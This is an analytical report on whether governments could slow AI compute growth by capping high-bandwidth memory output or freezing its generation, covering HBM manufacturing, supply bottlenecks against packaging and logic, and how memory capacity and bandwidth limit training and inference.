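# Limiting high-bandwidth memory as a way to slow the growth of AI compute

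## High-bandwidth memory and the two ways of limiting it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory built from thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. The manufacturer stacks the dies and connects them through the silicon, and the stack sits beside a processor to supply it with data quickly. Almost every leading AI chip, meaning a data-centre processor for training or running AI models, carries several stacks. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

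Some researchers and campaigners want governments to slow the growth of AI compute, the total processing power available for training and running AI models, so that safety research and regulation have time to catch up. Their plans mostly target finished chips or processor factories. Governments could also limit how much HBM the three companies produce, or forbid them to advance it beyond a given technical level. Whether either measure would work, or cost less than limiting processors or packaging, depends first on what goes into an AI chip.

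### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip is a package containing several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the model's parameters and intermediate results. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cuts the logic die from an advanced-node wafer, a silicon disc processed at the 3 to 5 nanometre class, which is also used for phone and PC processors. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a data release from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the usual process for joining the die and the stacks, TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot provide enough connections.

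High-bandwidth memory needs so many connections because memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read or write per second, equals the number of data connections times the bits each one carries per second, divided by eight. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare a standard DDR5 memory module with a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, both running at 6.4 gigabits per second per connection. The module delivers about 51 gigabytes per second and the stack 1,638. The stack's bandwidth is 32 times higher entirely because it has 2,048 data connections and the module has 64. Nobody can run 2,048 connections per stack across an ordinary circuit board at that speed, so the memory has to sit millimetres from the processor.

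Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of HBM in eight 36 GB stacks, each made of twelve 3 GB dies. One B300 therefore contains 96 memory dies beside its two large logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from roughly half of the component cost of leading US designers' AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Over the same two years, those designers' annual spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, and HBM accounted for around $20 billion of the increase.

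### How manufacturers make a stack

Production begins in a DRAM factory, or fab, much as it does for ordinary memory. Machines print hundreds of memory dies onto a silicon wafer, but each die has room for columns of vertical connections called through-silicon vias. The manufacturer makes these by etching narrow holes deep into the silicon and filling them with copper.

At this point the wafer is about three-quarters of a millimetre thick and the copper does not reach its back. The manufacturer glues the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds the back away until the wafer is tens of micrometres thick, thinner than most human hairs. This exposes the ends of the vias. The manufacturer then adds tiny metal contacts, tests the dies, cuts the wafer apart and discards the dies that failed.

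The manufacturer stacks the good dies on a base die, a chip that passes signals between the memory and the processor. Bonding machines align each die over the one beneath and join the contacts with heat, and an insulating material fills the gaps. A finished stack has 8, 12 or 16 memory dies. The manufacturer seals it, tests it again at working speed and temperature, and ships it to the packager, usually TSMC. Much of the process consists of testing because a stack that fails after packaging can ruin the logic die and the other stacks packaged with it.

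Taller stacks are harder to make. As an illustration, if each die has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the stacking and a single failure ruins the stack, eight-die stacks succeed 92 per cent of the time and sixteen-die stacks 85 per cent. If the chance per die is 97 per cent, those figures drop to 78 and 61 per cent. Consistent with this, Ma and Patterson, both engineers at Google, report that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, which they attribute to taller stacks and denser dies. Standard DDR4 memory fell to 0.54 of its 2022 price per gigabyte by 2025. All memory prices then jumped in 2026 on unexpected demand, but Ma and Patterson expect HBM and DDR4 prices to diverge again.

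### Three producers, and one pool of wafers

Every HBM stack starts as a DRAM wafer, so an HBM maker must first be able to make competitive DRAM, and few companies can. DRAM is a commodity with high fixed costs and large price swings, and downturns have driven several makers out of the market. Germany's Qimonda went into insolvency in 2009. Japan's Elpida followed in 2012, and Micron bought it the next year. That left SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the only large producers at the leading edge. A newcomer would need a modern DRAM process, years of practice at stacking with few failures, and approval from chip designers, who test a supplier's stacks before using them in an expensive package. SK Hynix was the largest HBM supplier of the three through 2025. A company's headquarters don't fully determine which governments have jurisdiction over its production, since Micron is a US company but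 makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan.

China is trying to add a fourth source, led by the memory maker CXMT. *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an AI Frontiers article on gaps in US export controls, gives a best guess of about 7 million "dies" of Chinese HBM in 2026, enough for some 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. That chip estimate holds only if "dies" means whole stacks. Under the article's assumptions of eight stacks per chip and a 70 per cent yield, 7 million stacks would equip about 610,000 chips, but 7 million single dies, at eight to a stack, would equip fewer than 80,000. If the figure does refer to stacks, Chinese output is already too large to leave out of a global limit, even if it consists mainly of the older HBM3 generation.

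HBM and ordinary DRAM are made in the same fabs, so making more of one means making less of the other. The trade ratio is the number of gigabytes of ordinary DRAM a maker could produce with the wafer capacity that one gigabyte of HBM uses. Micron has put it at about three to one, while one press report of a July 2026 outlook by the market researcher TrendForce gives four to one. HBM yields fewer gigabytes per wafer partly because its dies give up area to vias and to the circuits behind the wide interface. The rest of the loss comes from dies that pass their first tests but end up in stacks that fail.

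If each gigabyte of HBM displaces three of ordinary DRAM, the 288 GB in a single B300 displaces 864 GB, enough for 54 laptops with 16 GB each. At four to one, it displaces enough for 72. This tradeoff sets HBM apart from the other parts of the chip for policy. According to Epoch AI, HBM goes almost exclusively into AI products, so a limit on it would barely affect other buyers directly. Nor would a limit have to leave fabs idle, because memory makers could use the spare wafer capacity for the ordinary memory that goes into phones and computers. The makers would lose the higher margins they earn on HBM, and buyers of ordinary memory would benefit from the extra supply.

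### The volume cap and the generation freeze

A volume cap limits how much HBM the makers may produce in a given period. As an illustration, if governments held worldwide output to 2.88 billion gigabytes a year, that would be enough for ten million B300s, which carry 288 GB each, or about twenty million of Nvidia's older H200s, which carry 141 GB each. The cap fixes the total amount of memory and lets chip designers decide how many chips to spread it over.

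A generation freeze bans the production of HBM beyond a stated technical level, whatever the quantity. Governments might allow HBM3E, on the market since 2023, and forbid HBM4, which arrived in 2026. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the fastest HBM3E stack moves 1,254 gigabytes per second and an HBM4 stack moves 2,048, so a chip with eight stacks would be limited to about 10 terabytes per second instead of about 16. Such a freeze would still allow Samsung to double the number of its HBM3E production lines.

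A cap alone therefore lets the makers keep improving the speed of each gigabyte they are allowed to sell, while a freeze alone lets them keep adding gigabytes. A government could impose both, but it would then have to define and police two sets of rules.

### Existing proposals to limit AI hardware

Proposals to control AI hardware are now fairly detailed, and memory has a small part in them. The most complete legal draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22.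 To make this verifiable, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and put export controls on the inputs for making them.

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies the 2025 book that Scher and colleagues take as their starting point, has a draft treaty with notes that discuss HBM. The drafters observe that two or three companies dominate HBM, and they suggest its production as one of the first things to monitor, along with the fabrication of logic dies and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly. They also propose using HBM to identify AI chips, since a large amount of it helps distinguish them from smartphone chips made by similar processes. They would let chip production continue because they expect large benefits from permitted uses, and they set no limit on HBM. They would consider banning all new AI chips only if monitoring and anti-smuggling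 measures proved infeasible.

The closest proposal to a volume cap is the "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Governments would license the production of high-performance AI chips and divide a global quota among the producing countries. The proposal draws on the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled medicines and the output targets of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. Memory bandwidth is one of the measures that could determine which chips fall under the quota, and the plan lists equipment for making HBM among the items to track.

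Their quota counts chips, though, and the amount of memory per chip can change. The B300 has more than twice the memory of the H200, and a designer working under a quota would have good reason to give each permitted chip more memory. A quota in gigabytes of HBM would prevent that response, but Al Ramiah and colleagues do not consider one. On the separate question of when to halt a training run, they prefer a count of operations because they judge memory measures too complex and variable to be the main trigger.

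Others would go further and stop all production of AI accelerators, or dismantle the plants that make them. The choke points in these proposals are Nvidia's designs, TSMC's fabs, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

The most widely discussed plan of 2026 is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The first step is joint control over the supply of new chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text. Alexander considers this step easy because only a few companies can design or fabricate AI chips. His examples are Nvidia, Huawei, TSMC, Intel and SMIC, and include no memory makers. In a second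 Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he describes registration and inspection for chip factories, and possibly tradable production limits for consumer hardware if its output approached twice the present level.

Plan A slows growth by limiting the quantity of compute as well as by inspection. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, report that nations in the scenario hold growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading the allowances. They add that the agreement would eventually include every country that controls part of the chip supply chain. South Korea's role in producing memory would be enough for it to qualify.

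In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter argued for a variant that relies mainly on heavily restricting compute supply and puts less effort into holding back algorithms. The commenter guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, without showing how. An HBM cap would be one way to carry out such a policy, though the comment does not specify a method.

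There appears to be no published design for a worldwide cap on HBM or for a freeze at one generation. The closest legal precedent is the US export controls, which Epoch AI credits with effectively closing the Chinese market to foreign HBM after December 2024. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month. The controls restrict who may buy HBM without limiting how much is produced worldwide, and US chip designers took up nearly the entire supply in the second half of 2025.

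## Whether memory is the input that limits AI chip output

A cap on HBM reduces the number of AI chips only if memory is scarce relative to the other parts of the package. Each chip design needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so the industry can make only as many chips as its scarcest input allows:

chips = min(logic dies / dies per chip, HBM / HBM per chip, packaging / packaging per chip)

The input with the smallest of these values limits chip output, and extra supply of the others adds no chips. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, applies the same rule to export licences. It examines whether making older chips for Chinese customers would use up inputs for newer American ones.

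### Two cuts of the same size

Suppose the industry makes only Nvidia's B300, which has two logic dies and 288 GB of HBM, and each CoWoS wafer yields 16 finished packages. In this example, with invented yearly quantities, TSMC makes 30 million good logic dies, enough for 15 million chips, and memory makers produce 3.6 billion GB of HBM, enough for 12.5 million. But TSMC can package only 625,000 wafers, which limits output to 10 million chips and leaves the memory for another 2.5 million unused. If governments cut HBM production by 20 per cent, to 2.88 billion GB, there would still be enough for 10 million chips, so chip output would not fall.

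If TSMC expanded its packaging to 900,000 wafers, enough for 14.4 million chips, memory would limit output to 12.5 million. The same 20 per cent cut in memory would then lower output to 10 million chips, a loss of 20 per cent. If TSMC expanded only to 750,000 wafers, packaging would limit output to 12 million chips, and the cut would lower it to 10 million, a loss of about 17 per cent. Limiting memory can therefore reduce chip output even if memory isn't the scarcest input beforehand, as long as the cut is deep enough to make it the scarcest. The part of the cut that only removes surplus memory doesn't reduce output.

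In practice, the industry makes many chip designs that use inputs in different proportions, which is why Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* warns that counts of finished chips don't show which input limits output. The H200 and B200 use the same type of HBM3E, with six stacks in each H200 and eight in each B200. If makers can't increase the supply of those stacks, 100,000 H200s would use 600,000 stacks that could have gone into 75,000 B200s. IFP calculates that each extra H200 would then displace B200 production with 1.7 times the H200's processing performance.

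### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public attempt to find which input limits AI chip output. It estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went to the four largest AI chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The components go into a chip at different times. For example, a chip shipped in January 2025 used a logic wafer from September 2024. Epoch AI shifted each year of supply back to account for these delays.

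| Input | Time before shipment | Supply for 2025 chips | Share taken by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced-node wafers (3–5 nm) | about 16 weeks | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| HBM | at least 8 weeks | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 8 weeks | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

The supply figures come from three kinds of evidence. For logic, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from advanced nodes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up the result because TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced-node production. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and assumed that sales grew through each year. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI took outside estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and drew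 a straight line between them.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI added the growth in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to its own estimates of chip sales, because unsold chips have also used up components. It then converted chips into wafers, packages and gigabytes using die sizes, yields and memory per chip. Most of these numbers are uncertain, so the researchers gave each a range with a most likely value (a triangular distribution). They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly drew a random value from every range and calculated the shares. The published results are the medians, with 90 per cent intervals.

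Epoch AI concludes that HBM and packaging were the main bottlenecks in 2025. The share estimates support this more strongly for packaging than for HBM. The packaging estimate measures capacity, so a share above 90 per cent leaves little room for more chips. The HBM estimate measures sales, and the four designers could have bought over 90 per cent of the HBM sold even if makers had been able to produce far more. Other evidence, such as sold-out order books, is needed to show that HBM was scarce. The 12 per cent share of logic does not mean that TSMC had idle wafers, because other customers were using most of them. The AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC companies, which is why Epoch AI later described logic as a "softer constraint".

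The estimates have other weaknesses. Companies report revenue by segment, not by chip, so the sales volumes depend on assumed prices and product mixes. Chip designers and TSMC don't disclose most die sizes and yields, and errors in these figures affect every share. Epoch AI also guessed how much of Nvidia's and AMD's inventory was for AI chips, and assumed that half of their unfinished chips had only a logic die so far. It left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, which probably understates their consumption. These errors could move the HBM and packaging shares by several points, but they are unlikely to change the finding that AI chips use a much larger share of HBM and packaging than of advanced-node wafers. The logic estimate would have to be more than seven times too low for AI chips to use 90 per cent of those wafers.

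In its May 2026 post, Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity at roughly 80 to 85 per cent. The post estimates the share for each quarter, and this figure is for the period after TSMC had expanded, whereas the earlier study averages over the whole production year. Averaging accounts for most of the gap between the two estimates. If the designers took 98 per cent of capacity in the first half of the year and 82.5 per cent in the second half, when capacity was larger, their share for the year would be about 89 per cent. Revised estimates of chip sales or capacity might explain the rest.

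### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the first major bottleneck. In late 2024 and early 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC nearly doubled its monthly capacity during 2025, and memory became the tighter constraint. The designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept rising as they moved to chips with more memory, such as the B300 and Google's TPU v7. Nvidia's share alone rose from roughly 45 per cent of world HBM consumption in early 2024 to over 75 per cent by the end of 2025.

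Part of that jump came from US export controls rather than scarcity. The controls had just removed most Chinese buyers, which raised everyone else's share and, by itself, left them more memory to buy. Customers' behaviour is better evidence of scarcity. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the lithography machines to equip them. Micron's executives said in December 2025 that they could meet only half to two-thirds of demand for memory, according to IFP.

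By then the other inputs were short as well. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times capacity, and some customers reportedly offered double the usual price. TSMC had sold out of CoWoS packaging into 2026, and Nvidia had reserved 800,000 to 850,000 packaging wafers for that year, more than half of the projected total. Chip designers order enough of each component for the number of chips they would like to sell. Every supplier can therefore have more orders than it can fill even when only one input is limiting output, so order books alone don't show which input that is.

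A cap on HBM would still work if another input were slightly scarcer than memory. For example, if packaging could support 5 per cent fewer chips than memory, a 20 per cent cut in HBM would remove about 16 per cent of chips. The cap would be much weaker if memory were far more plentiful than the other input, so the size of any memory surplus matters more than which input limits output in a given quarter.

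### The shortage at the end of 2026

In October 2026 SK Hynix said it expected demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, because leading-edge processes are difficult and new fabs take years to build. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that the company had signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years, with prices that follow the market within an agreed range. The agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in volume and revenue in the last quarter of 2026.

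Samsung also already has buyers for all of its 2027 HBM4 output, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), a Russian report based on coverage by the technology site Wccftech. Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last into 2028. Jaejune Kim, who runs its memory sales, attributed this to the next generations, HBM4E and HBM5, whose dies will be larger and have more metal layers. Fewer of these larger dies fit on each wafer, so makers will need more wafer capacity to produce the same number of stacks.

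Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts should be discounted somewhat. SK Hynix's forecast also covers memory in general. A sharp rise in sales of ordinary DRAM for servers drove its record third-quarter revenue, while HBM4 was only beginning to ship in quantity. A shortage of ordinary DRAM makes HBM production harder to expand, since both use the same wafers. But because the wafers are shared, AI chip designers can bid for those that would otherwise go into phones and PCs, much as they can with logic wafers.

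How quickly makers can turn those wafers into HBM depends on equipment for the later stages. Hanmi has a near-monopoly on the bonding machines that SK Hynix uses to join its dies, and IFP judges that a shortage of these machines limits SK Hynix's HBM output at least as much as a shortage of DRAM wafers does. To ease the shortage, SK Hynix is in talks over bonding, cutting and inspection machines for HBM4, which it wants to install in the first half of 2027, equipment suppliers said in November 2026. An industry source quoted in 권 (2026), *"AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고"…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*, said the likely site, a converted fab in Cheongju, could add more than 20,000 wafers a month at full operation.

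A new memory fab, by contrast, costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to build, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The HBM shortage could therefore end before the DRAM shortage if makers convert enough of their existing wafers to HBM, so 2030 is an unreliable date for HBM in particular.

Nvidia's purchases are stronger evidence than the memory makers' forecasts, because Nvidia will have to pay if it has overestimated its needs. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to late October 2026, an increase the company attributed mainly to multiyear memory contracts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). The contracts show that Nvidia expects memory to stay scarce, but not that memory limited its output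 that quarter.

IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, named components besides memory when she described the effort to increase supply: silicon wafers, advanced packaging and substrates (the layered boards that carry the finished package). On the same day, NVIDIA (2026) announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrate capacity. A shortage of substrates would limit output in the same way as a shortage of memory, so the formula would need a term for substrates too.

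### Packaging and supplier qualification

Packaging is still tight, though probably less so than memory. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce expected CoWoS packaging capacity to reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the shortfall to narrow from about 20 per cent to about 10 per cent over the year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC told investors in October it would ensure enough CoWoS capacity for its customers. A month earlier, however, Chen (2026) had found in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging and TSMC's two most advanced logic processes were still in short supply.

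Growth in packaging wafers also overstates growth in chips, because newer packages are larger and fewer fit on a wafer. Some customers are looking for alternatives to TSMC. Intel is preparing to expand its competing process, EMIB-T, for products due in 2027. In Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*, Wei suggests that TSMC would help customers who chose Intel and then couldn't get enough capacity. He probably wouldn't suggest this if he expected TSMC's own lines to be completely full.

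Cortex Advisory, the consultancy that wrote the note in TechSoda, argues that supplier qualification is now the real limit, so a memory maker gains more from Nvidia's approval than from a new production line. A maker whose HBM fails Nvidia's tests for one generation of chip may have to wait for the next. Nvidia approved all three makers' HBM4 in June 2026, but early estimates put SK Hynix's share of the supply for Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of chips, at 60 to 70 per cent and Samsung's at 20 to 30 per cent.

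Qualification could weaken a cap, because it determines which stacks count as supply. If one maker had idle lines because Nvidia had rejected its stacks, a limit on that maker would not reduce AI chip output. As of late 2026 there is little sign of idle lines, and Samsung has sold its HBM4 a year ahead. Cortex Advisory itself says that the bottleneck moved from packaging to the allocation of HBM, so its argument is mainly about which company profits from scarce memory and does not dispute that memory is the scarce input.

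### Logic after the move to 3 nanometres

Other than memory, logic is the input most likely to limit AI chip output in 2027. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, uses a 4-nanometre process, but Rubin uses 3 nanometres, as do Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. According to IFP, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027.

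When AI chips use 86 per cent of 3-nanometre wafers, their designers can no longer get many more by outbidding phone companies. Even if every other customer gave up its 3-nanometre wafers, the supply for AI could rise by only about 16 per cent. The supply of logic wafers would then limit AI chip output as tightly as packaging did in early 2025.

TSMC is responding by adding 3-nanometre capacity well after the process entered mass production, something it normally avoids. On its October earnings call, it announced new fabs in Taiwan for the first halves of 2027 and 2028, one in Arizona for the third quarter of 2027 and one in Japan for 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, a transcript in Chinese). TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, which is likely to add capacity sooner than the new fabs. Most of those fabs will add little before late 2027, so logic and memory could easily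 swap places that year as the input that limits chip output.

### Electricity and data centres

Power, by contrast, limits how many chips companies can install and run. Kress described land, power and buildings as critical to data-centre construction. TSMC sent its own staff to check building progress and electricity supply at American data centres, and Wei said in October that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion in 2026 and would bear much of the loss if Wei were wrong.

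Evidence from older chips is mixed. The cost of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, so computing power was scarce. Yet Nvidia was holding about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, according to IFP. If a lack of chips had been the only obstacle, customers should have wanted them. The chips could have gone unsold because data centres short of power were waiting for newer chips that do more work per watt, because Nvidia was asking too much, or because it was keeping them for Chinese customers.

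If power were the limit, a cap on HBM would at first only reduce the number of chips waiting to be installed in data centres. Nvidia's sales and memory contracts kept growing, which suggests that power was not generally the limit in late 2026. Memory was probably the tightest limit for most of the year, but packaging and 3-nanometre logic were nearly as tight.

### Signs that memory had stopped binding

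If there were a surplus of memory, HBM stacks would first build up while waiting for packaging. Epoch AI assumes that the raw materials Nvidia and AMD hold for AI chips are mainly HBM, so if those inventories grew faster than chip shipments for several quarters, memory would probably be arriving faster than TSMC could use it. Deliberate stockpiling would look the same in the accounts, so the memory makers' behaviour is also useful evidence. If they cut HBM prices, or moved wafers back to ordinary DRAM, while AI chip output was still limited, something other than memory would have become the limit.

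Average HBM prices would be slow to reflect a surplus, because SK Hynix's long-term contracts keep prices within a range and Samsung's contracts cover 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity. Prices in new contracts and for uncommitted output would change sooner. A fall in the price of HBM relative to DDR5 would not be clear evidence of a surplus, since a worse shortage of DDR5 could also cause it.

Other measurements would help identify what had replaced memory as the limiting input. Longer waits for CoWoS would point to packaging. Higher premiums for 3-nanometre wafers, together with phone makers staying on older processes, would point to logic. A growing stock of the newest finished chips would point to power, buildings or finance.

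Demand could also fall. By late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since mid-year, although the company had just reported record revenue. Ganglani (2026), in *SK Hynix says memory shortage will last through 2030*, attributes the drop to fears that delays in data-centre construction and doubts about returns would slow spending on AI. If customers ordered fewer chips than the industry could make, no component would limit output, and a cap on HBM would have no effect unless governments set it below that lower demand.

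## How memory capacity and bandwidth limit what an AI chip can do

A limit on HBM could affect both how many AI chips are made and what each one can do. Designers short of HBM might put less of it on each chip, and a freeze on new HBM generations would stop the memory from getting much faster. These chips would be much slower at some tasks and almost as fast at others, so the effect on AI would depend on what developers use them for.

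### The roofline model

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. It can fetch the next numbers while it works on the current ones, so a task takes about as long as the slower of the two activities. Engineers express this with the roofline model:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a task does per byte it moves from memory. If a chip reads 8 trillion bytes a second and does 100 calculations with each byte, it does 800 trillion calculations a second, even if its logic die could do 5,000 trillion. Doubling the bandwidth would double its speed, while a faster logic die would make no difference.

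The two limits are equal when the intensity is the peak arithmetic speed divided by the bandwidth. Memory limits tasks below this critical intensity, and arithmetic limits tasks above it. The peak speed depends on the number format, because chips can do more calculations per second with shorter numbers. In the widely used FP8 format, each number takes one byte. NVIDIA gives the B300 a peak of 5 petaFLOPS at FP8, which is 5,000 trillion calculations a second, and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. Its critical intensity is therefore 625 calculations per byte. The same division for other Nvidia chips gives:

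| Chip | Peak speed at FP8 (petaFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Critical intensity (calculations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 | 3.35 | about 600 |
| H200 | 2 | 4.8 | about 420 |
| B200, B300 | 5 | 8 | 625 |
| Rubin | 17.5 | 19.2 | about 910 |

The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's current specifications. NVIDIA also advertises 50 petaFLOPS for Rubin, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and includes calculations the chip can skip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* gives a higher bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, which would lower Rubin's critical intensity to about 800.

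### Pre-training and reading a prompt

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, arranged in large matrices. To process one token (a word or part of a word), the chip multiplies each weight by another number and adds the result to a running total. That is two calculations per weight, or two per byte at FP8. The intensity (calculations per byte read) is low when the chip reads the weights for a single token, but rises if it processes thousands of tokens with each reading.

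During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The text already exists, so the chip can process many tokens at once. For example, passing 8,192 tokens through an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix takes about 1.1 trillion calculations. At FP8, the chip has to move about 200 million bytes of weights, inputs and outputs. The intensity is about 5,500 calculations per byte, nearly nine times the B300's critical intensity. This multiplication would still run at full speed if the B300 had half its bandwidth.

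Whole training runs are much less efficient than this one multiplication, because chips wait for data from one another and some smaller operations do little arithmetic for each byte they move to or from memory. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pre-training reaches only 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. They use this range for a cost estimate. It is not a measurement, and it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from memory.

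Pre-training also needs memory capacity. The chips have to hold the weights, the corrections to them, the running averages that the training method uses, and many intermediate results. Developers can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites a method that cuts the memory for those results by up to a factor of five with only 20 per cent more calculations.

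When someone sends a prompt to a finished model, the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, much as in pre-training. A prompt of about 340 tokens is enough to exceed the B300's critical intensity in the example above, so arithmetic speed is the main limit on how fast a model can read a long document.

### Decoding and the KV cache

When a model writes an answer, a stage called decoding, it produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip therefore has to reread all the weights the model uses.

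If a model reads 100 GB of weights per step, a chip with 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) a second of memory bandwidth can run at most 80 steps a second. For a single conversation, that is 80 tokens a second, and a logic die ten times faster would not raise the limit. At FP8 the model has 100 billion weights, so at two calculations per weight for each token, the chip does 16 trillion calculations a second, about 0.3 per cent of the B300's peak.

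Operators get around this by batching, which means serving many conversations each time the chip reads the weights. With 32 conversations, the same 80 steps per second would produce 2,560 tokens. If the chip had to read only the weights, a batch of about 313 conversations would bring it to its critical intensity.

Each conversation needs memory of its own, however. To write the next token, the model refers back to every earlier token in the conversation. The chip stores two sets of numbers for each of those tokens, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The size of this store, the KV cache, is:

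bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. With two bytes per number, each token takes up about 328,000 bytes in the key-value cache. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that a conversation of 4,096 tokens needs 1.3 GB and one of 131,072 tokens needs 42.9 GB. Four of the longer conversations would need more memory than the model's 140 GB of weights. GPT-3's older design would need 618 GB for one conversation of 131,072 tokens, so developers have already shrunk the cache considerably.

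The next table combines the two demands on memory. It assumes 100 GB of weights, a cache the size of Llama 3 70B's, and a single chip with 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The speeds are upper limits because the calculation leaves out every other delay.

| Chip memory | Tokens per conversation | Conversations that fit | Data read per step | Steps per second | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
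| 288 GB | 4,096 | 140 | 288 GB | 28 | about 3,900 |
| 288 GB | 131,072 | 4 | 272 GB | 29 | about 120 |
| 144 GB | 4,096 | 32 | 143 GB | 56 | about 1,800 |
| 576 GB | 4,096 | 354 | 575 GB | 14 | about 4,900 |

With 288 GB of memory and short conversations, batching raises the chip's output almost fiftyfold compared with serving a single conversation. The chip still uses only about 16 per cent of its peak arithmetic speed, because its memory has no room for more conversations. With long conversations, only four fit and output falls by 97 per cent.

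Halving the chip's memory cuts output by slightly more than half, since the weights take up 100 GB either way. Doubling the memory raises output by only about a quarter, because reading it at each step then takes twice as long. Halving the bandwidth would halve output in every row.

With conversations of 4,096 tokens, this chip could not reach its peak arithmetic speed even if it had unlimited memory capacity. Each added conversation requires the chip to read another 1.3 GB at each step but do only about 210 billion more calculations, or about 160 per byte, which is a quarter of the B300's critical intensity. In this example, only conversations shorter than about 1,000 tokens could reach that intensity. Patel and Singh likewise say that bandwidth limits attention, the part of the model that reads the cache, at any batch size during decoding.

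Operators usually spread a large model over several chips. Each chip then holds fewer weights and has more room for caches, but the chips have to exchange messages at every step. Ma and Patterson consider memory and the delay from these messages the two main obstacles to fast decoding, and faster HBM would not remove the delay. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. This saves arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold all the weights, and a large batch will use most of them at every step.

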